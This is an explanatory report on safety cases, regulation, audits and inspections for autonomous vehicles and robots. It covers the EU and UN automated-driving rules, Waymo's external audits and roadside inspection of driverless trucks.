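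Mobile robots also face surroundings that their designers cannot list in advance. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot in an open work yard whose engineers never thought of bicycles. An evasive manoeuvre that works for pedestrians may be wrong for a cyclist. They propose an assurance case, a broader term for structured arguments such as safety cases. It would state such assumptions explicitly, and a supplier could pass them to the manufacturer. A maker of infrared person detectors, for instance, would have to declare that its product works only if the worker's clothing lets enough heat through.

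Humanoids are a harder case because most machine safety measures work by stopping the machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that combine learned software with physical action, notes that stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. When the power is cut, brakes hold a fixed arm in place, but a two-legged robot falls over.

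The contact limits show how serious a fall would be. If a humanoid 1.5 metres tall and weighing 60 kg tips over from its feet like a rigid rod, its head is moving at 2.4 metres per second by the time it leans at 30 degrees. The effective mass at the top of the rod is a third of the total, or 20 kg, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.49 metres per second against a person's chest. The head would therefore be moving at about five times the limit before the robot was halfway down. Padding and a controlled collapse would help, but no choice of walking speed can bring the head's speed within the limit.

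The Machinery Regulation permits a stop that keeps the motors powered where operation requires it, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A humanoid could therefore stop by standing still and balancing. The manufacturer would then have to show that balancing is reliable enough to count as a safety function. If the balance software uses machine learning, the manufacturer would also face the question of what "self-evolving" means again.

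In 2025 an ISO working group began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Without an applicable standard, a manufacturer has to show that its robot meets each legal requirement individually, using its own tests and specifications. That evidence may not carry over to the next model or task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that results for one configuration remain valid after a material change. For a humanoid in a factory, the easiest claim to support is still that nobody can come within falling distance while the robot is switched on, which a fence and an interlocked gate can ensure.

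## What a regulator asks to see: the UN and EU rules for automated driving

EU law already requires manufacturers of driverless road vehicles to submit most of these kinds of evidence in one file. Under EU type approval, a manufacturer may not sell a type of vehicle until a national authority has approved it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what the authority must receive and check before it approves an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task.

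The EU rules apply to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and to valet parking, in which a car parks itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026. Until then, no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type could be registered in the EU each year. The European Commission is lifting that limit for valet parking first.

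### Three layers of documents

The information document is the shortest part of the file and becomes part of the approval. It describes the operational design domain, the sensors, the maps, the acceptance criteria, the safety concept and the validation results, including their uncertainty. It also contains the manufacturer's declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, which is only a claim, like the robot cell's declaration of conformity.

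Most of the evidence for the safety claim is in a longer documentation package, which the authority keeps for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps a third, confidential layer, containing the hazard analyses and detailed validation results, and lets the authority inspect it, for instance at the manufacturer's engineering offices. An assessor therefore has to visit the manufacturer and ask whether its analysts considered a particular hazard.

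### How safe the vehicle has to be

The European Commission defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria from accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, derived from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is equally free of unreasonable risk.

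If 1,500 vehicles each ran ten hours a day, they would run for about 5.5 million hours a year and, at exactly that rate, cause a death about every two years. Because the criterion counts hours, it is stricter per kilometre for faster vehicles. A shuttle averaging 20 km/h would be allowed one death in 200 million kilometres, and a truck averaging 80 km/h one in 800 million. Demonstrating such a rate takes tens of millions of hours of driving, so before approval the figure can only be a target that the manufacturer supports with other evidence.

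A system can perform well on average and still have a dangerous weakness, as SMIRK did with the construction worker. The rules therefore call for comparisons with manual driving both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The comparison by scenario is harder to make because accident statistics may show how many pedestrians die at night, but they seldom show how often drivers encounter pedestrians at night without an accident.

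Other requirements concern what the vehicle does, and some are weaker than they look. After an accident, the system must aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal driving until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe operational state. The Cruise robotaxi's pull-over resembles the manoeuvre this clause requires. The general duty to give human life the highest priority would count against dragging a pedestrian, but the clause on accidents doesn't mention people under the car, and the vehicle's self-checks would not necessarily detect them.

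### The safety concept and the organisation behind it

The safety concept describes the measures that keep the vehicle safe when something fails, and when nothing fails but the system misreads the situation. The manufacturer must support this concept with an analysis that works from possible hazards down to the design and from the design up to possible hazards. The Commission lists FMEA, fault trees and STPA as suitable methods. The analysis must also cover misuse, loss of connection, poor maintenance and mistakes by remote operators.

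The authority, or a technical service (a test organisation acting for it), assesses all this through spot checks. It must establish that the argument is "understandable and logical", that the vehicle's functions implement it, and that the validation plans cover a reasonable range of scenarios. The assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and must record which version of each document they inspected. Approval means that the authority accepts the remaining risk for the vehicle's entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the vehicle's lifetime.

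A manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system (SMS), the processes and responsibilities by which it manages safety over the product's life. Before issuing it, the authority audits how the company sets requirements, tests, tracks failures, releases software, trains staff and learns from incidents. The certificate lasts at most three years. While it is valid, the manufacturer must arrange independent internal audits, for example every two years. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle may lose its approval too.

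The original text applied parts of this duty to suppliers. The European Commission has since widened the provision to cover any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the system, including service providers. This matters for robotaxis because contractors may clean the sensors or handle the vehicles' requests for assistance.

### Tests that the authority runs or watches

The authority may not base an approval on simulation alone. It must conduct or witness physical tests of whatever is relevant to the operational design domain, such as lane keeping, lane changes, junctions, roadworks, parking and avoiding people and objects in the lane. The manufacturer declares the system's limits. The authority then chooses the combinations of speed, target, position and road curvature, so the manufacturer cannot tune the vehicle to one known test.

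One test checks for what the SMIRK group called ghost braking. The vehicle must not brake at more than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Without this test, a manufacturer could do well in the collision tests with a car that brakes hard for everything.

For a vehicle or a person entering the lane, the European Commission gives a formula for the latest moment at which the system must still be able to avoid a collision:

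minimum time to collision = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β the maximum deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose occupants all wear seat belts, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the three terms are 1.39, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds, which add up to 1.64 seconds. If another car cuts in with more than that left before impact, the collision counts as avoidable.

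When a car cuts in, the limit is easier for a shuttle with standing passengers, because hard braking would throw them to the floor. The assumed deceleration is only 2.4 metres per second squared, which raises the minimum time at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds. For pedestrians and cyclists, the assumed deceleration stays at 6 metres per second squared even when passengers are standing, so passengers bear some risk in order to protect people outside the shuttle.

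The tests in the list are a minimum, and the Commission does not specify how often the authority must repeat them. Passing them cannot establish a low failure rate. A vehicle that hit one pedestrian in every thousand crossings would get through ten runs without a collision about 99% of the time. A failed run can show that the manufacturer's file is wrong, but a pass gives limited support to the untested parts of the file.

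The 2026 amendment added separate tests for valet parking, including tests with objects behind a curve and at the top and bottom of a ramp. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. However, the manufacturer specifies the test object, the "smallest relevant object", which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Read literally, this definition could allow a system that cannot detect a crawling toddler to take the test with a larger dummy. The authority sets the pass criteria and can add scenarios, so it can close this gap if it asks why the manufacturer chose that size.

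### Whether to believe a simulation

Manufacturers need simulation because they cannot stage thousands of near-collisions on a track. The rules call the evidence that supports a simulation a "credibility assessment."

The manufacturer writes a simulation handbook that has to answer several questions:

- Which version of the tools produced each result, and can somebody run it again?
- Which data did the engineers use to build and calibrate the models, and how good were the data?
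- Does the code solve its equations correctly, without unstable or unrealistic results? The rules call this verification.
- Which inputs change the result most?
- How closely does the simulation match the real world for this purpose? The rules call this validation.
- How uncertain are the results once the errors in data, parameters and modelling assumptions have been added up?

The last answer should lead to a safety margin. Suppose a manufacturer simulates a car stopping for a pedestrian and repeats 20 of the runs on a track. The real car stops an average of 0.3 metres beyond where the simulated one did, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.4 metres. A margin of the average plus two standard deviations would be 1.1 metres, so a simulated stop 0.8 metres from the pedestrian should not count as safe.

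SMIRK would have had trouble here because its radar signatures were crude and there was no real car to compare its braking with. The assessment would still have allowed the simulator's results as evidence, but only for claims that don't depend on realistic radar.

The manufacturer still has a good deal of freedom because it proposes the accuracy threshold, though it has to justify it. The authority examines the handbook and may carry out physical tests of the complete tool. The text is unclear about who judges the simulation team's expertise. It says that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on this "with that of the manufacturer", which literally forbids the authority to defer to the manufacturer. But the previous sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration, for example under the quality standard ISO 9001. This suggests the drafters meant that the authority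 may not replace the manufacturer's judgment with its own.

### Reports after approval

In-service reporting is the duty to tell the authorities how the approved system performs on the road. The most serious events are called critical occurrences. These are collisions with the system engaged in which somebody needs medical help, an airbag deploys, or damage exceeds "a certain threshold", which the text does not specify. The manufacturer must notify the authorities and the Commission of critical occurrences without delay.

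| Event | Report within a month | Yearly report |
|---|---|---|
| Critical occurrence | Yes, besides the immediate notification | Yes |
| Driving outside the operational design domain | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to reach a minimal risk condition when needed | Yes | Yes |
| New safety-relevant scenario | If the manufacturer modifies the system to remove an unreasonable risk | Yes |
| Failure that makes the system call an operator | No | Yes |
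| Misuse, tampering, maintenance and connection problems | No | Yes |

The yearly report has to show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. This connects the operational record to the safety argument, which a list of accidents alone would not do. Most of the data are totals per hour or per kilometre. The authorities may ask for the supporting data, and the manufacturer should tell them how it pre-processed the data.

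The vehicle must also record collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and requests to remote operators, each with the time, position and software version. A regulator investigating an accident like Cruise's could compare this log with the company's account. The regulator would have to request the log, since the rules don't require the manufacturer to attach it to the first notification.

### The UN rules of 2026

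The EU's rules cover a few uses of fully automated vehicles. Two newer UN instruments also cover private cars that drive themselves on a motorway and ask the driver to take over when necessary. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted both in June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, explains why there are two. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and these countries then recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to put it into national law.

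Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by 30 January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects, or one that accepts the regulation but gives notice that it will not begin applying it when it enters into force.

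Both instruments require a safety case, which a type-approval authority or a designated assessor reviews. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least at the level of "a competent and careful human ..." (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The other main requirements resemble the EU's. UN News (2026) lists audited safety management systems for the whole life cycle and strict credibility criteria for test environments, including simulation. Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road tests, and the authority can run confirmatory tests to check whether the vehicle's behaviour matches the claims in the safety case.

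The EU's rules set numerical limits, but the draft GTR sets no quantitative performance limits, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by another law firm, Sidley, which quotes the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said both drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

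A fixed list of tests goes out of date, and manufacturers can train their systems to pass it. But without fixed limits, two authorities may disagree about the same safety case, and under mutual recognition a manufacturer can take its case to the more lenient one. A common guidance document is meant to reduce that risk. The May 2026 draft explains how to structure a safety case, approach confirmatory tests and report occurrences, without adding obligations (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The forum may not adopt it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so Regulation No. 185 could be in force for some weeks before its guidance is final.

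Authorities will need that guidance for reporting, among other areas. The UN rules separate critical occurrences from significant ones, and the draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. In October 2026 the British delegation called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent, according to working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The European Commission's delegation asked for measurable criteria, including a threshold in every vehicle category for delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. If manufacturers read the definition differently, an authority cannot compare their reports.

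The British delegation also found requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. Manufacturers must still meet these requirements, but each authority has to work out how to check them. Japan raised a larger problem with end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model drives the vehicle. Engineers find it hard to see why the model acted as it did or to reproduce its behaviour. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and amend the rules later. For now, manufacturers of end-to-end systems have to write their safety cases under rules that do not specifically address such systems.

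### One claim in the file: yielding to a pedestrian at night

Suppose the maker of a robotaxi claims: "At up to 50 km/h, on lit streets in its operating area, the vehicle yields at night to pedestrians who are crossing or about to cross." An authority working under the EU rules might handle the evidence like this:

| Evidence | What the authority does |
|---|---|
| Description of the operational design domain | Reads it, and checks how the vehicle recognises that a street is too dark |
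| Hazard analysis | Samples it at the manufacturer's offices: dark clothing, glare, a person between parked cars |
| Validation results | Samples them: how many night crossings, with which people, and how many misses |
| Simulated night crossings | Reads the handbook, and may repeat a few runs on a track |
| Track test with a pedestrian dummy | Runs or witnesses it, and chooses the speed, position and lighting |
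| Drive through a town with pedestrian crossings | Runs or witnesses it |
| SMS certificate | Checks that it is valid and covers this type of vehicle |
| Reports after approval | Reads them, and may ask for the data behind them |

The EU rules require a vehicle in town to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at any vehicle speed up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the minimum time to collision is 1.64 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 27 metres and a pedestrian at 5 km/h walks 2.3 metres. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the vehicle would hit the pedestrian in the middle of it, the pedestrian is still half a metre outside the lane when the vehicle has to react. A system that waits until somebody enters its lane would react too late, so the authority should look for evidence that the software predicts where people at the kerb will go.

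For a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the rule only requires the vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A robotaxi that approached at 50 km/h and hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h would satisfy it, so meeting the rule doesn't show that the vehicle yields to pedestrians. A manufacturer that claims it does has to limit the claim to pedestrians in view or provide stronger evidence, for example that the vehicle slows down beside parked vans.

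Darkness is the part of the claim that an authority could most easily leave untested. The rules require tests "under different environmental conditions" within the operational design domain, and the limits for pedestrians starting to cross apply whatever the conditions. But the list of track tests does not mention night, so an authority could vary the weather, run every test by day and accept the manufacturer's own evidence for night. That would be a poor choice for this claim, because a camera receives much less light at night and a technician can repeat the same dummy test after sunset at little extra cost.

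The authority should also ask for validation results broken down by type of pedestrian. If the network misses people in dark work clothes, a track test with one standard dummy will probably not reveal it, so the spot check of the data is more useful here than another track test.

Under Regulation No. 185, the same documents would support an explicit argument, and the assessor could trace the claim to them. With no 60 km/h limit or 20 km/h reduction to apply, the assessor would have to judge what a competent and careful driver would do on that street at night. Such a driver might well slow down beside the van, so the UN standard could be stricter.

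### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority reviews a file before sale. There is also no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. Sidley points out that US vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case that an assessor has to judge. The firm says the United States "almost certainly will not" turn the GTR into regulation. Inside Global Tech cites NHTSA's request for public comment on the draft as a sign of growing alignment.

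That request, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), asked whether the requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with US standards and how they might affect innovation. It did not commit the agency to anything. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a second consultation, on voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The agency is asking about much the same documents as the UN requires, but manufacturers could ignore the guidance. Outside audits in the United States are also mostly voluntary.

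China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, goes further than the UN template. It appeared on 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notification. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers both systems that hand control back to a driver (Level 3) and systems that need no driver within their operating conditions (Level 4). China's representative told the UN working group in January that the national rules were based on the draft GTR but had additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer selling in both Europe and China may be able to reuse much of its safety case, but will probably have to run more tests.

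### The secret data behind Tesla's Dutch approval

Under all these rules the evidence goes to regulators, and none of the EU's reporting duties requires it to be published. The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system has caused a dispute over this, because the regulators kept the safety data secret. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to watch the road throughout, so it falls outside both the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles and Regulation No. 185. A separate UN Regulation, No. 171, covers driver assistance, and the EU has moved to allow cars with such systems in unlimited numbers.

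One argument for secrecy is that publishing detailed results could harm a manufacturer commercially, because they show where its system fails and could help competitors learn how it works. Manufacturers may also write more candidly for an authority than for the public and its lawyers. Raw collision rates can also mislead readers who compare motorway driving with city driving.

The risk of misleading comparisons can equally be a reason to publish the figures, since outsiders need them to correct such comparisons. A supervised system's low collision rate may reflect attentive drivers more than good software, so outsiders would also need to know how far it drove on each kind of road, how often drivers intervened and what happened when they didn't. Pedestrians and cyclists are among the people most exposed to an error, and they never agreed to rely on the regulator's judgement.

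Secrecy also makes it harder for one authority to check another. According to the record in GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the UN's competence requirements apply to authorities that receive an approval as well as those that grant it, and the British representative answered that they apply only to the granting authority. A receiving country may therefore have nobody qualified to challenge the file. Under the EU's 2022 rules, the model annex to the certificate lists the test scenarios and overall results but leaves out the separate test reports, which give the test conditions and measurements. The certificate also lists documents that "can be obtained upon request" but doesn't specify who may request them.

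Manufacturers can reasonably keep source code and full hazard analyses confidential. They have a much weaker case for withholding total distance, interventions and collisions by type of road, and the definitions behind those totals, because these reveal little about the design. Manufacturers of fully automated vehicles already have to compile similar totals for the authorities every year. In October 2026 the European Commission's delegation proposed confidentiality rules for sharing in-service data under the UN regulations, so governments have not yet settled who may see such figures.

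## Audits and inspections: robotaxis, driverless trucks and drones

No American authority reviews a safety file before a driverless car goes on sale, so a company that wants an outside review has to pay for one. In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced that the German testing and certification firm TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. Waymo says it is the first autonomous driving company to complete outside audits of both.

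The audit took several months. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policy documents on writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process. They also checked, partly through multiple interviews, whether staff apply the policies consistently.

TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against two criteria. The first was the best practice for safety case assessment from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group under the engineering society SAE. The second was ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases in systems and software. It specifies what an assurance case must contain and how its claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions must connect, but it does not set requirements for the quality of the contents. The auditors concluded that the programme follows all of the AVSC guidance and satisfies the ISO standard.

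### What a process audit can establish

The finding is about how Waymo builds its safety case. Suppose the case claims that "the vehicle gives way to ambulances with sirens on", and supports this with trials on quiet suburban streets. An auditor can establish that the claim is properly worded, that somebody other than its author reviewed it, and that the test report includes a date and a software version. The case could pass all these checks even if the vehicle fails to detect a siren beside a motorway. A good procedure requires somebody to ask whether quiet streets were enough, and the auditor can check that somebody asked, but the right answer depends on engineering judgement that the procedure cannot supply.

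In a notorious medical device case, the German firm TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of the French manufacturer PIP for years while PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such an auditor has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, though it must act on signs that something is wrong.

A process audit still adds what the delivery robot's terms call backing evidence, which more test reports would not. An outsider cannot check every document behind a robotaxi, but each one is a little easier to believe if staff follow sound rules for reviewing claims and retiring old test results. The audit can also show that a company ignores its own good policies, which nobody could detect by reading them.

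An audit is direct evidence for claims about how people do their work. TÜV SÜD's staff spent several days watching Waymo's remote assistance operation, in which human agents give a car extra information when it meets something unusual. They confirmed that the operation's policies and practices follow AVSC's guidance on remote assistance.

The audit did not settle the public argument about remote assistance. In March 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the practice across the industry. Markey (2026) had found that companies differed in where their remote operators work, their qualifications and how much connection delay they allow, and he called the industry "deeply opaque". Waymo's audit announcement covers none of these three points. Readers learn that the operation meets the guidance, but they would need the guidance and the auditors' notes to know what that means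 for a car waiting for a remote operator to respond.

A pass is stronger evidence that a programme is sound if auditors fail most unsound ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of safety case programmes are sound and that auditors pass 95% of those. If they also pass half of the unsound programmes, a pass raises the probability that a programme is sound from 70% to 82%. If they pass only a tenth of the unsound ones, it rises to 96%. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention how many claims the auditors sampled or whether they asked for corrections, so an outsider can hardly tell which figure is closer. There is also a selection effect, because developers can announce the audits they pass and not mention the rest.

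### The first-responder programme

TÜV SÜD had already reviewed Waymo's first-responder programme in 2024, using another AVSC document, AVSC-I-01-2024, as the criterion. The programme includes a guide for emergency services, first issued in 2018, and training for more than 15,000 responders from over 75 agencies. In this review, the reviewers also took part in closed-course tests of the vehicle. According to Waymo, they confirmed that it could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes.

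Because it included tests, this review is stronger evidence about the vehicle than an audit of documents would be. But as with the EU's track tests, a few runs without a failure cannot show that the failure rate is low, and Waymo's account doesn't give the number of runs.

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers about what he called a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with the police and other emergency responders. NHTSA had documented several cases in which vehicles drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, according to Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026). The agency promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their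 solutions.

Morrison called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448. He rejected the defence Cruise's chief executive had used after the San Francisco accident, writing that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

The letter named no company and set no penalty. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) links it to Waymo, which has the largest American robotaxi fleet. The article cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which responders had to take physical control of a Waymo car. In one of these incidents, responders were on their way to a mass shooting. In June an officer moved another Waymo car that was blocking the way to a gas explosion.

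These incidents don't prove that TÜV SÜD was wrong in 2024. Nobody has published how many emergency scenes Waymo's cars passed without trouble, and both the fleet and its software have changed since the tests. The incidents are also some evidence for one part of the programme, since Waymo had developed a procedure for officers to disengage a car and move it by hand, and officers did move the cars. But because the cars needed moving, a safety case that cites the 2024 review for the claim "the vehicle does not obstruct responders" would now need newer and more specific evidence to address the incidents, such as the rate of obstructions per thousand emergency scenes.

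### Who does the checking

Waymo chose its auditor, TÜV SÜD, and the audit criteria came from an industry consortium. Waymo's head of safety best practices says the company has spent years "informing industry best practices". Industry involvement is normal for technical standards, because few people outside the industry know enough to write them, but it means that the auditors assessed Waymo against criteria that developers had helped to set.

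Independence is a matter of degree:

| Assessor | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The team that built the system | Knows the design and where its doubtful points are | Shares the assumptions that went into it, and wants to launch |
| A colleague outside the team | Has access to confidential data; notices what the team no longer sees | Has the same employer, who decides on pay and promotion |
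| An outside firm that the developer pays | Has seen other companies' work; has a reputation to protect | Wants the next contract; the developer sets the scope |
| A public authority | Can demand documents and refuse or withdraw permission | May lack specialists, and often relies on the developer's data |

UL 4600 requires a self-audit and an independent assessment. But the assessor may be a company employee, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, which covers the 2020 first edition. Koopman, the lead technical contributor, encourages companies to instead use an outside body such as a TÜV firm, UL, Intertek or Lloyd's Register. The third edition added trucks and kept both self-assessment and independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

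Allowing an employee to serve as the independent assessor has a practical justification. An assessor needs to read source code, hazard analyses and records of internal disagreements, and a company may show these more readily to a colleague than to a firm that also works for its competitors. A small developer may also struggle to find an outside assessor with the right knowledge. The arrangement can work if the assessor reports to the board, has no part in the launch schedule and can put objections on record, but without those protections the assessor has little independence.

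A company that conforms to UL 4600 receives no special certificate and might not even announce that it conforms. Koopman says that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". This removes the temptation to pay for an assessment just to advertise it, but it also leaves passengers and city officials with no way of learning whether an assessment took place or what the assessor objected to.

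The usual objection to paid certifiers is that they depend on the companies they judge. In September 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified the stability of a mining dam at Brumadinho. About four months later the dam collapsed, killing about 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of both the mining company and TÜV SÜD, which denies legal responsibility. The collapse is weak evidence about an audit of documents in California, done by different people under different rules, but it does show that readers need to know what a certifier examined, even when the certifier is well known.

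The evidence on how payment affects auditors is better. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the normal rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real ones were usually higher. The new rules made their reports far more truthful, and the factories then polluted less.

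Two of Gujarat's remedies would be easy to apply to safety cases, although measuring smoke is simpler than judging a safety case and Gujarat's auditors were probably under more pressure than a large international firm would be. An authority could assign the assessor and collect the fee from the developer, and it could send a second assessor to repeat part of the work. In the EU, the manufacturer also pays the notified body, but the member state can withdraw the body's authorisation. The EU's statutory audits of safety management systems go further, because an authority issues the certificate.

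### Inspecting a truck without a driver

Finding a worn brake pad takes an inspection, and driverless trucks have made that an awkward problem.

In the United States, a truck driver ordinarily checks the vehicle before a trip, and officers inspect some trucks again at weigh stations and on the roadside. During a full inspection, the officer asks the driver to press the brake pedal, switch on the lights and hand over documents. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of North American enforcement agencies, sets the inspection procedures. In its yearly inspection campaigns, officers typically find about one truck in five dangerous enough to take off the road until it is repaired.

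A CVSA working group that began in 2018 concluded that existing roadside inspections were incompatible with trucks operated by an automated driving system, according to CVSA (2023). The group developed eight options and, for trucks that need no human driver, chose to move the inspection to the start of the trip and make it stricter. CVSA's board approved the inspection standard in 2022 and the operating policy in May 2025.

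CVSA (2025) sets out how this "enhanced inspection" works:

1. An inspector employed by the trucking company examines the truck before it leaves. The inspector has taken CVSA's course and passed its exam. There were 68 certified inspectors in June 2025.
2. The truck may leave only with zero defects. An ordinary truck can legally continue with some minor ones.
3. The inspector uploads the result to a CVSA database before the truck enters a public road. The record includes each item on the checklist, the inspectors' names, the vehicle's identity, mileage and weight, and whether it carries hazardous material.
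4. As the truck approaches a weigh station, it signals that its driving system is engaged. The station's screening system retrieves the inspection record and shows it to the officers, who can let the truck pass.
5. Within 24 hours a certified inspector must examine the truck again, which starts a new 24-hour period. With an expired record, the truck loses its right to bypass the station.

Officers stop a passing truck only if they see an imminent hazard, a traffic violation or a breach of the size and weight limits. If the truck sends no signal, it is treated as driven by a human with the automated system off, and normal screening applies. The truck must therefore be able to follow an instruction to pull in even when its radio has failed, and the operator's safety case ought to include this claim.

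In September 2026 Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026) reported that Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, had begun connecting its trucks to PrePass, a system that many American weigh stations already use. The work starts in Texas and Louisiana. Officers can verify a truck's inspection information, let the truck bypass the station or send it further instructions.

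The inspectors work for the company that wants the truck on the road, but CVSA controls their training and qualification, so the scheme falls between self-assessment and an outside check. State enforcement staff also carry out random inspections at the terminals and compare the weights in the database with their own measurements. Scales built into the road provide another check on the weights. Weight is the only item in the record that a sensor can check on every passing truck, so companies have a good reason to report it accurately. An officer has to go to the terminal to check the brakes.

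A daily inspection is also a weaker check on a driverless truck, because the truck can travel farther between inspections. American rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a long rest, which at 65 mph is about 715 miles. A driverless truck that stops only for fuel might run for 22 hours and cover 1,430 miles. Nobody is aboard to smell a hot brake or hear a tyre coming apart, so the developer needs either sensors to detect such faults or an argument that they seldom develop within a day.

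### Where the inspection fits in Aurora's safety case

Aurora, an American company, has run driverless trucks commercially since 2025 and has published the outline of its safety case. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, it is fail-safe when something breaks, the company continuously improves, the whole operation is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

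An inspection record belongs several levels below these. A simplified version of one branch might look like this:

- Claim 1: The truck drives proficiently on its approved routes.
  - Claim 1.1: From 65 mph, a loaded truck stops within the distance that the software assumes. Document: braking test report.
    - Claim 1.1.1: Every truck leaves the terminal with brakes and tyres as good as the test truck's. Document: enhanced inspection record.

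A test of one truck counts for the fleet only if Claim 1.1.1 holds. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), a truck that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 106 metres to stop, excluding reaction time. A typical tractor and trailer have ten brakes. If two are defective and the truck loses a fifth of its braking force, the distance grows to 132 metres. A truck whose software allowed only 106 metres would then hit a queue of traffic ahead, even if it had detected the queue correctly. Under CVSA's criteria, two defective brakes out of ten are also enough to take an ordinary truck off the road.

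Inspection records become more useful as they accumulate. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora and the manufacturer International are introducing new trucks with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles. At 1,000 miles a day, a truck would reach a million miles after 1,000 days and about as many inspections. If Aurora keeps the results, it can use them to identify parts that wear out sooner than the designers expected. Inspection records from the older trucks are weaker evidence for the new hardware.

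Kodiak reports progress on its safety case as a percentage. In September 2026 it described the case for driverless long-haul trucks as 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and still planned to launch by the end of the year. Investors can learn something about the schedule from this figure, but it is a poor measure of safety because one unsupported claim about braking or pedestrians can leave the top claim unproven, and teams often finish the easy claims first.

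### What an inspector cannot see in software

An inspection can reveal a cracked brake disc, but not that a neural network misses people in work clothes, because the network looks the same and runs just as smoothly as one that detects them. Clean sensors don't show that a vehicle will drive safely either, since the Cruise robotaxi's sensors were clean on the day it dragged a pedestrian.

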